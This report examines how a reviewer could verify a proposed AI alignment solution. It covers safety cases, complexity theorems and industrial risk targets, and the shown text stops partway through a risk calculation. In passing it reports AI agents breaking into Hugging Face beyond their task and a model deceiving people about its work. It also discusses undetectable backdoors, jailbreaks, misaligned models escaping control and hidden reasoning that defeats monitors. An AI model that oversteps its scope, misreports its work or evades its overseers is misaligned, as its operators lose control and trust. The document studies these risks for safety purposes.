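# Verifying a Proposed Solution to AI Alignment, and the Error Rate That Would Be Acceptable

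## What a proposed solution to alignment is, and what it means to verify it

An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct match what the people responsible for it intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, traces the concern with alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. A system can be misaligned without malfunctioning. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident. Großmann recounts that the agents had recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued anyway. One of them explained that the task was otherwise impossible and that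 its peers were doing the same.

A proposed solution is a method, argument, proof or body of evidence offered to show that an AI system is, or will be, aligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, reports that some researchers now think the field is most of the way to a solution, although for most of the 2010s many expected that people might have to solve the problem at the first attempt or face extinction. One programme director at a British research agency cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Großmann holds the opposite view, that alignment is an ongoing task and no single property of a model could settle it.

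Someone still has to make decisions about particular systems, and it is usually the developer's staff. Outsiders have begun to take part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give four independent evaluators access to OpenAI's internal models, source code and training data. In this report, "reviewer" means anyone who takes part in these decisions, whether inside or outside the developer.

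### Four forms of a proposed solution

Much alignment work has gone into training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimization learns from such comparisons without a separate model of what people like, and Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate the feedback. Anyone who proposes such a method as a solution is claiming that a model trained with it will behave as intended in situations that training never covered. The preferences, examples and principles are always finite, as Großmann points out, so the claim goes beyond what they cover. A reviewer therefore needs evidence about the trained model, not just a description of the method.

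A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the form in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases for the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. The author starts with one top claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on something a reader can inspect, such as a test result or an analysis. Older industries maintain the document from the start of development until the system is retired, and it can grow very long. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

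To give a mathematical proof, the developer describes the system exactly, lists assumptions, and deduces that the system has some property in every case the description covers. This is appealing because testing covers only the cases that somebody ran. Work on "guaranteed safe" AI aims for such proofs, but *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* lists it among approaches still in development and calls its adequacy speculative. For now, a theorem in a real submission would more likely cover one component or a simplified model of the system than the whole system.

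The last form is a checklist of conditions for release. The developer commits in advance to tests, safeguards and approvals, and releases the model only if every item is in place. Leading companies already publish policies like this, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they include conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models into tiers by what they can do and sets required controls for each tier. When GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity, the company delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, and limited the most advanced features to vetted users, according to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026). A checklist's value depends on having the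 right items, and showing that they are right requires an argument of one of the other kinds.

Developers can combine the forms, and often will. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the broader term "overall safety assessment" for the final result. In the paper, this is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). It can be a safety case, a risk report or a single expert's judgement.

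### Verification, validation and the two possible mistakes

Before anyone can check a claim, someone must state exactly what it is in a written specification. Verification is checking that a system or argument meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification captures what people need. Suppose the specification for an AI agent is that it never sends data to an address outside an approved list. Engineers could prove that the agent meets this specification, but the agent might still leak data through an approved address. The verification would be sound, but validation would have failed to catch that the specification allows such leaks.

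The specification also has to be fixed in advance. Großmann notes that intentions are not directly observable, and that if nobody specifies them beforehand, people can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended. His example is an AI system that, in the year 2000, invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This would have been aligned conduct given the intentions and knowledge of the time. But if transformers later contributed to some great harm, the system would count as misaligned under a standard based on outcomes. A misaligned system can also do no harm because it never gets the opportunity, so a clean record does not establish alignment. Without a fixed specification, a reviewer has no standard by which a verdict could be correct or incorrect.

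A reviewer who has a specification can still approve a proposed solution that is wrong (a false acceptance) or turn down one that is right (a false rejection). Bowkis and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways an alignment programme can fail. Researchers may find no solution and know it, which is unpleasant but leaves them free to hold the model back. Or they may fail while believing, on evidence that looks compelling, that they have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about this second failure, which is a false acceptance.

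Two cases from 2026 show the difference. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In remarks to the *Wall Street Journal* quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. If the tests misjudged a sound model, that was a false rejection, and OpenAI can train another. With GPT-5.5, an earlier model, the risk was a false acceptance. AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).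 The release may have been safe, but outsiders had only OpenAI's word for it and could not tell whether the acceptance was correct or false.

The word "risk" covers two further quantities. A system's failure rate is how often it fails once deployed, measured per hour, per use or per year. The error rate of the check is the probability that an approved solution is wrong. Suppose someone argues that a model will misbehave once in a million uses. That failure rate holds only if the argument is correct. If the argument rests on a false assumption, the true rate might be one in ten. A reviewer who thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of such a flaw cannot honestly report the risk as one in a million.

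Großmann stresses that even rare failures add up when a system runs at large scale. These failures tend to happen one at a time, whereas a wrong argument is wrong about every copy of the model from the first day.

The error rate of the check is also different from the share of wrong solutions that get past the reviewer. A reviewer who stops 99 out of every 100 wrong submissions will still approve mostly wrong ones if hardly any of the submissions are right. The reviewer therefore needs a rough estimate of how often such claims are true.

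### Why a false acceptance may be impossible to correct

Engineers in most fields can tolerate a fair number of false acceptances because when a component fails, investigators find out why and the next design is better. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, grants in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that humanity usually solves technical problems this way, and that this may not work for alignment. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until late.

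Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment is hard to verify because researchers lack direct feedback on it. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, scoring it on a benchmark, adjusting and repeating. To measure alignment as directly, they would need to give the model a real chance to take harmful actions, which they cannot do safely. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal state, and experiments on weaker models, and must judge what it implies about how the model would act if it had that chance. If their judgement is too optimistic, a misaligned system may be in use before anyone catches the error.

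*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats loss of control inside an AI company as the state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI systems' changes in time to prevent serious harm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people may identify this state only once containment has become difficult or impossible.

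The best-known version of the argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that we have to succeed on the "first critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines that phrase in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. In its usual sense, the critical try comes when an AI system first gains the ability to disempower all of humanity if it chose to. From then on, safety depends on what the system chooses, and people may not know that the moment has arrived. Carlsmith argues that having only one try is not frightening in itself. Every sip from a new bottle of water is a first critical try with respect to poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also get hard things right the first time.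 The moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough in similar settings with lower stakes. For Carlsmith, the important question is whether AI offers such settings.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment must be right on the first critical try, but argues that some things can be learned before then. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher's response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further. It argues that capabilities have grown continuously, so failures should grow in size along the way, and developers should learn something from each model about the next. If humanity failed, it would be after many chances to succeed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise expects progress to come from repeated rounds of experiment, and cites alignment's continued improvement as encouraging. Anthropic's *Putting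 up Bumpers* concedes more, proposing that developers can learn to catch a misaligned model and correct course even if they cannot solve alignment.

The events of 2026 support part of this. The Hugging Face attack and the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra were failures of systems that could not take over the world, and people studied them and reacted. It is harder to say whether the lessons carry over to more capable systems. One commenter on the non-review describes a case where systems above some level of ability reliably hide their aims, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the schemers not capable enough to hide their aims, and would have to trust that their methods hold across the whole range between those two levels.

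Bowkis and colleagues observe that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch because their intentions appear in their written reasoning. They warn that techniques tested on such models may not scale beyond human level. Misalignment may also become harder to catch this way, as Rediff cites reports that GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning in internal computations that leave no readable text.

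Plans to correct mistakes afterwards can fail because a mistake can destroy the means of correcting it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of the Viking 1 Mars lander, which NASA's engineers built to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair faults from Earth. In 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. A misaligned model with access to the systems that monitor it could deliberately destroy the means of correcting it.

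So the reply gives the reviewer valuable evidence, but it does not make a false acceptance safe. People can probably undo a mistaken approval if the model is too weak to resist correction. They may not be able to with a much stronger model, so approving it relies on the assumption that what held for its predecessors still holds.

### An invented submission

An invented case illustrates the reviewer's problem. A developer has trained a new model and wants to release it. The developer claims that the model will not act to escape its operators' control, so they will still be able to constrain, audit, reverse and halt what it does. The claim covers attempts as well as successful escapes, so even an attempt that the operators block would make it false. The developer submits five things to support the claim.

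| Part of the submission | Size | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Written argument | 1,000 steps | Leads from the evidence to the claim |
| Research papers | 10 | Support the argument's assumptions about how such models behave |
| Machine-checked theorem | 1 | Establishes a property of a mathematical model of the system |
| Test episodes | 10,000, with no failure | Show how the model behaved when it had openings to escape |
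| Release checklist | 60 items | Records the conditions the developer undertakes to meet before release |

A test episode is one complete run through a set task, and a failure is any episode in which the model acted to escape. "Machine-checked" means that the developer wrote the proof in a proof assistant, software such as Lean that lets a computer check every step. The ten papers may share an assumption. If AI systems helped write them, they may also contain errors that human readers tend to miss.

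The reviewer has to approve or refuse the release, and has set a target for false acceptance. If the reviewer approves, the probability that the claim is wrong should be no higher than 1 in 1,000. This figure is illustrative, since a real one would depend on how much harm a wrong approval could do. The target applies to the error rate of the check, so a model does not meet it just by misbehaving in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes.

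## Whether checking a solution is easier than finding one

The reviewer in the invented case did not train the model or write the 1,000-step argument, and will spend far less time on both than the developer did. This arrangement only makes sense if checking a solution is easier than producing one. Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether it is. The answer also matters for a popular plan for solving alignment, in which AI systems would do much of the research and people would judge the results.

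### The case for delegating

Paul Christiano argues from ordinary experience that checking work is often easier than doing it. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. A customer can tell that a program is useful without being able to write one. People routinely delegate work in such situations, and Christiano thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance that someone will catch bad work.

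Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, considers a stronger claim, that people can avoid accepting any bad alignment proposal, even if they also reject some good ones. He is not very worried about false rejections, because an AI system can use more computing time to produce another proposal. If people never accepted a bad one, developers could train a model on human verdicts until it produced good alignment research. Leike thinks such reliable evaluation is probably too much to hope for, although he does not rule it out for the first systems that can do useful alignment research. He is more optimistic about the modest claim that people with AI assistants are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

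### P, NP and coNP

Computer scientists have an exact version of the idea that checking is easier than finding. Suppose 60 switches control a single lamp through a complicated circuit, and you have the wiring diagram and want to know whether any setting of the switches lights the lamp. There are 2^60 settings, about a billion billion, so a computer testing a billion per second would need more than 36 years to try them all. But if someone gives you a setting that works, you can quickly confirm it by tracing it through the diagram. That setting is called a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes the answer "yes" easy to check.

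P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a certificate for "yes" in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, which would make finding a solution sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. The lamp problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it is in NP itself.

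Now suppose the lamp triggers an explosion, and the manufacturer claims that no setting will ever light it. A single setting that lights the lamp would refute the claim, but it is less clear what would confirm it. Some panels have an easy proof, such as a gap in the only wire that leads to the lamp. For panels in general, nobody knows of a short certificate, and most researchers believe none exists. Problems like this, where a "no" answer has a short certificate, belong to the class coNP. The claim that a system never does X has the same form as the claim that the lamp never lights.

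### The reply: all situations, and an adversary

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the intuition that checking is easy comes from problems in NP, which are by definition the problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that finishes instead of running forever. Anyone can do this with one line that prints "hello".

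Checking a solution can be harder than finding one. It is trivial to write a program that halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it ever stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742. Running the program does not settle it either, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

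Wentworth says checking is hard because it has to cover all possible inputs, especially when somebody may be searching for the one the checker missed. He says reviewing a paper is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes alignment in similar terms. Mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make the system do, even under conditions the evaluation did not include. A reviewer therefore learns more from the 0.1% of cases a model failed than from its 99.9% score.

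The concern grows when an AI system writes the proposal. People who propose alignment methods make honest mistakes, but they seldom design a method to look safe when it is unsafe. A model trained to win approval gets better at producing whatever wins approval, which may not be good research. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a powerful AI would consider possibilities that people cannot check, and that any plan capable of saving the world would be too complex for people to verify before carrying it out. One participant in the debate with Leike illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Among all texts of a certain length, perhaps 2^200 would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and only 2^100 of those would be correct. A system that selected only for looking promising would then be right once in 2^100 attempts.

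Christiano rejects this kind of counting because it would count against human proposals as much as AI ones and doesn't account for the reviewer's skill. He grants that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. But he thinks doing good work soon becomes easier in a long evaluation with well-informed critics looking for flaws. Much of the disagreement is about how soon that happens, and no experiment has yet settled this for alignment research.

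### Sending the work back

Christiano also points out that a reviewer can reject a solution that is too hard to judge. A reviewer who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that halts only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, can ask for another. The reviewer can also require a proof along with the program, which leaves the hard work to the person making the claim. No general method can decide whether a program computes a given function, but checking a proof that it does is routine.

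Web engineers already avoid one hard verification problem by limiting what users can submit. It is difficult to verify that a stranger's web code is harmless, so most websites do not accept such code from users. They offer a simpler format in which users cannot write anything dangerous, which mostly removes the verification problem.

His other argument is that flaws are easier to confirm than to find. An expert may need months to find a security hole in a large program, but once someone reports it, others can usually confirm it by attacking the program. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Christiano looked at some of the results and judged that a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. If the same is true of alignment research, the reviewer mainly needs good critics, and some could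 be AI systems.

Wentworth replies that people would also miss flaws too subtle to confirm, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano's answer is to look at fields where the truth eventually comes out, as when someone who claims to have found a security hole then breaks into the system.

Software flaws are easy to confirm by demonstration, but only some alignment flaws are. If a critic predicts that a model will try to escape when it comes across an unguarded password, testers can plant a password and watch. If the critic predicts that the model will try only when it could really succeed, testers cannot safely create that situation, so the reviewer has to judge the prediction by the argument for it.

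Confirming flaws one at a time also never establishes that none are left. A developer can fix each reported problem and ask for more, but if the critics eventually find nothing, that is evidence of a sound solution only to the extent that they could have found any remaining flaws. Rejecting wrong submissions and asking for new ones has a similar limit, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong one to be accepted. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of accepting each wrong submission, and the chances are independent, the probability of accepting at least one out of 100 is 63%. Allowing repeated attempts is therefore safe only when the check almost never accepts something wrong.

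Both sides cite cryptography as an example. Christiano thinks it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. A critic replied with the example of AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had put into learning what makes a cipher good, including discovering the attacks it must withstand. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. Both positions can be right, because researchers in a mature field can check a new design with little effort once they have learned how, and alignment researchers are still learning how.

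Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He distinguishes empirical research, such as testing whether a training method reduces deception in current models, from conceptual research, such as working out whether evidence about current models carries over to stronger ones. Scientists have long experience evaluating empirical work and can repeat an experiment they doubt. Conceptual work gives much less feedback, and experts often disagree about its quality. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first help with empirical research, and that the results will help people decide when to trust AI systems with conceptual research. He adds that people can evaluate the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. A reviewer who cannot fully follow an argument may still find evidence about whether the system that wrote it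 tends to be honest.

### What the hardness theorems cover

Some researchers have tried to settle this question mathematically. Their results are often cited as proof that nobody can verify alignment, so the exact scope of each result matters.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about programs that can run for any length of time and use any amount of memory. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. If an algorithm could tell whether any given program ever does X, it could also tell whether any program Q halts. You could write a new program that runs Q silently and then does X, and it would do X exactly when Q halts. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts.

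*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides whether an arbitrary program's behaviour is aligned. Rice's theorem rules out such an algorithm. But *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) acknowledges that a deployed language model has finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Strictly speaking, the model is therefore not the kind of unlimited computer the theorem covers. An AI agent that runs in a loop and keeps notes in external files comes closer to being one.

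*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves a hardness result for finite networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any input within a stated range makes the network produce an output in a forbidden region, where linear inequalities describe both the range and the region. This problem is NP-complete, and deciding whether no such input exists is its coNP counterpart. Each unit is either on or off, and once you fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function and it is easy to look for a bad input. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off. The theorem covers properties that someone can write as linear inequalities on the outputs, and "does not try to escape" is far from such a property.

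*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a proof similar to the lamp panel example. The proof takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and constructs a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m possible inputs, and checking that is coNP-complete. Allowing a failure rate below 2^-m does not make the check easier, because a single bad input out of 2^m already exceeds that rate.

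Yao concludes that the tolerances society demands of dangerous technology, such as one failure in a billion, fall within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof does not support that conclusion. One in a billion is below 2^-m only when m is 29 or less. A system with 29-bit inputs has about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer could try them all. For longer inputs, one in a billion is above 2^-m, where the theorem does not apply.

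*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers, the design behind today's language models, in a simplified form where each position in the text attends to exactly one other position. It shows that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponentially growing amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

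Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this by showing that a small transformer can check whether a text counts correctly up to an enormous number. For each N they construct a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^N) symbols. With N = 10, that length is a number of more than 300 digits. The hardness therefore depends on inputs too long for anyone to store. If a bad input has to fit into a real context window, it is a short certificate that the system is unsafe, and deciding whether one exists is in NP. They suggest looking for transformers that cannot encode such counters and may therefore be easier to verify. They leave open how far their results on compactness extend to the attention mechanism in deployed models, which averages over many positions.

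Agarwal combines several of these results into a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never falsely accepts, complete if it never falsely rejects, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. No verifier can be all three over an unlimited range of inputs, although any two are possible.

Agarwal illustrates the part of the argument about finite evidence with a system whose only parameter is a threshold. The system receives a number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the number is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if the threshold is 0.05 or lower. An aligned system with threshold 0.04 and a misaligned one with threshold 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that never tests an input in that range cannot tell them apart, so it must accept both or reject both. Any n inputs the verifier chooses will leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide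 somewhere between 0 and 1.

The proof explains well why testing alone cannot certify a system. It is weaker as an argument about verification in general, because it assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs. In the example, a verifier could open the file and read whether the threshold was 0.04 or 0.06. Nobody can yet read a large model's aims from its parameters, but Agarwal's theorem does not rule out future methods that would make this possible.

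*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest developer can train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) with a hidden rule that changes its output when the input carries a secret signal. The signal can be a digital signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key, so a reviewer who tries inputs will never come across one that triggers the backdoor. This method works on any classifier. For certain learning algorithms that use random features, the paper also describes a backdoor that even someone with the model's parameters and training data cannot detect. Both constructions rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

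These proofs do not imply that ordinary training creates such backdoors by accident. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser and three colleagues, gives ways to remove backdoors without finding them, for some families of functions. In a related result, which Großmann cites, Ball and colleagues (2026) construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

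### Why one particular system may still be verifiable

Apart from the backdoor constructions, these theorems apply to procedures that must work for every system in some class. Großmann accepts that they are worst-case results and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify, but thinks worst-case analysis is appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee. The reviewer in the invented case has only one system to judge, and a single instance of a hard problem can be easy. For example, a lamp panel with a gap in its only wire is easy to verify, even though the lamp problem is NP-complete.

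*Reluplex* contains both the hardness proof and a program that does the verification. Katz and colleagues tested the program on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, and it handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the method works well in practice because it considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to, and often it does not have to. But the ACAS Xu networks are tiny compared with a language model. Bergsträßer and colleagues say practical tools for simpler networks have advanced a great deal over the last decade, while transformers remain largely out of reach.

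Developers can also design systems to be easier to verify. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes starting with components that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so nobody needs a verification method that works on arbitrary systems. For example, a standard feed-forward network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. Alignment is harder to guarantee than halting because someone first has to define a function that determines whether an output is acceptable, which the paper names as the main practical difficulty.

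A reviewer who accepts only checkable kinds of system will reject some that are safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable for any fixed verifier that never certifies something false. The paper measures the complexity of a case by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Above some level of complexity, there are policy-compliant cases that the verifier cannot certify, however much computing power it has, so it falsely rejects them. In terms of Agarwal's trilemma, the reviewer gives up completeness to keep the check sound and practical to run, which fits Leike's view that false rejections are the less serious mistake. They become a serious problem if every system powerful enough to be useful is also too complex to certify. None of these theorems shows whether that is so.

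Yao argues that worst-case analysis is the right standard for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad aims will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand that a system be safe on every input. But the worst case in the complexity theorems is the system that is hardest to verify, not the input on which a given system is least safe. If a system is simple enough, checking that it is safe on every input can still be easy.

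The systems that are hardest to check become relevant when someone wants the reviewer to fail. An honest developer has no reason to submit such a system and can redesign it on request, but a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor, as might a misaligned AI system that helps build its successor. How hard the reviewer expects the check to be therefore depends partly on who, or what, produced the submission.

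### Questions to ask about a submission

A reviewer can find out early whether a proposal is of a checkable kind by asking:

- Does the claim cover a limited set of cases, or everything that could happen?
- Did the developer supply evidence that is quick to check, such as a proof, or only the system itself?
- If the claim is false, could a critic demonstrate this safely?
- Did the developer design the system to be checked, and will they change it if it cannot be?
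- Could a person or AI system with a reason to hide a flaw have shaped this part of the submission?

The answers differ across the five parts of the invented submission.

| Part of the submission | What the reviewer can readily check | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Written argument | Whether a deductive step follows from earlier ones, once a critic has pointed to it | Whether the author overlooked an important situation, since an omission appears nowhere on the page |
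| Research papers | Whether the experiments give the same results when someone repeats them | Whether a shared assumption holds for this model, and whether any AI system that helped write the papers hid a flaw |
| Machine-checked theorem | Whether the proof is valid, because a computer can check every step | Whether the mathematical model matches the real system |
| Test episodes | Whether the records are genuine and contain no attempt to escape | Whether the model behaves the same way elsewhere, since another model could match it in all 10,000 episodes and still try to escape |
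| Release checklist | Whether the developer has met each of the 60 conditions | Whether meeting them is enough |

These parts support a claim about every situation the model might meet, but the submission contains no certificate for the whole claim. The reviewer could send it back and ask for something easier to check. For example, the developer could route every command from the model through a small program that permits only a short list of actions, and prove that no other command gets through. A reviewer could verify that proof, but it would establish less than the original claim. The filter limits what the model can do, while the developer has also claimed that the model will not attempt harmful actions.

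## Choosing an acceptable error rate

The reviewer in the invented case will approve the claim only if the chance that it is wrong is at most 1 in 1,000. That number needs a justification. AI has no agreed figure of this kind, but other industries have had numerical safety targets for decades, and people often suggest using them as a guide. The targets use several units, and some that look extremely strict turn out to be close to the others.

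### Targets in other fields

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects limits from several industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. This limit applies separately to each condition that could cause such a failure. Regulators chose it by assuming that an airliner has about 100 such conditions, which together would cause about one catastrophic accident in 10 million flight hours.

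The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. The unit for that limit depends on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure per demand | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
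|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Nuclear regulators use core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that seriously damage the fuel, per reactor per year. A common limit is one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one per 100,000 for new ones.

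The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, bases its limits on each person's yearly risk of death. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sets the highest tolerable risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must make it as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE calls the figures guidelines, and most industries keep risks well below the upper limits. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year.

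HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes to treat the risk of an accident at a single major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

### Converting the units

Equipment that fails once in a billion hours has about a 1 in 114,000 chance of failing in a year of continuous use, which is 8,760 hours. That is only about 11 times lower than the core damage limit for existing reactors, which is 1 in 10,000 per year. The two figures look a factor of 100,000 apart because one is per hour and the other is per year.

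To convert a probability of failure per demand into a failure rate over time, you need to know how often the demand occurs. Suppose an emergency valve fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If operators need it once in ten years, they can expect one failure in 10,000 years. If they need it ten times a day, they can expect three or four failures a year.

The reviewer's 1 in 1,000 applies to a single approval rather than a period of time, so comparing it with an annual limit requires the number of approvals per year. Annual risks also add up over a lifetime. A person who faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year for 80 years has about a 0.8% chance of dying from it.

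Two targets with the same unit can cover different events. An accident that damages a reactor core may kill nobody, while the aviation limit covers failures likely to destroy the aircraft. The total risk also depends on the number of systems. If 400 reactors each just met the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a core damage accident would happen about every 25 years on average.

### A target from individual risk

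Suppose every false acceptance would kill everyone. Each person's risk from an approval would then equal the error rate of the check. With one approval a year, the reviewer's target of 1 in 1,000 would expose everyone to the highest risk HSE tolerates for workers, which is ten times the limit for the public. The reviewer would need an error rate of 1 in 10,000 to meet the public limit, and 1 in a million for the risk to count as broadly acceptable.

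More approvals require a stricter target for each one. If reviewers approved 20 models a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error on each, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be about 2% a year. Keeping that chance within the public limit would require an error rate of about 1 in 200,000 per approval.

Many false acceptances would kill nobody. In the invented case, for example, the developer's claim is wrong even if the model only attempts to escape and the operators block it. The risk to each person is therefore the error rate multiplied by the chance that a false acceptance is fatal. If 1 false acceptance in 100 killed everyone, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a risk of 1 in 100,000 per approval, which is within HSE's tolerable range. But nobody has data for estimating how often a false acceptance would be fatal, and the risk is proportional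 to that probability.

Limits on individual risk also do not reflect how many people share the risk. If 8 billion people each faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, we would expect 800,000 deaths a year. HSE notes that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society would not accept.

### A target from the UK criterion for large accidents

HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people does take numbers into account. To extend it to larger accidents, assume that the tolerable frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. Frequency multiplied by deaths then stays constant, at 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01 deaths a year. For an accident that kills 8 billion people, the tolerable frequency is:

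0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10^-12 a year

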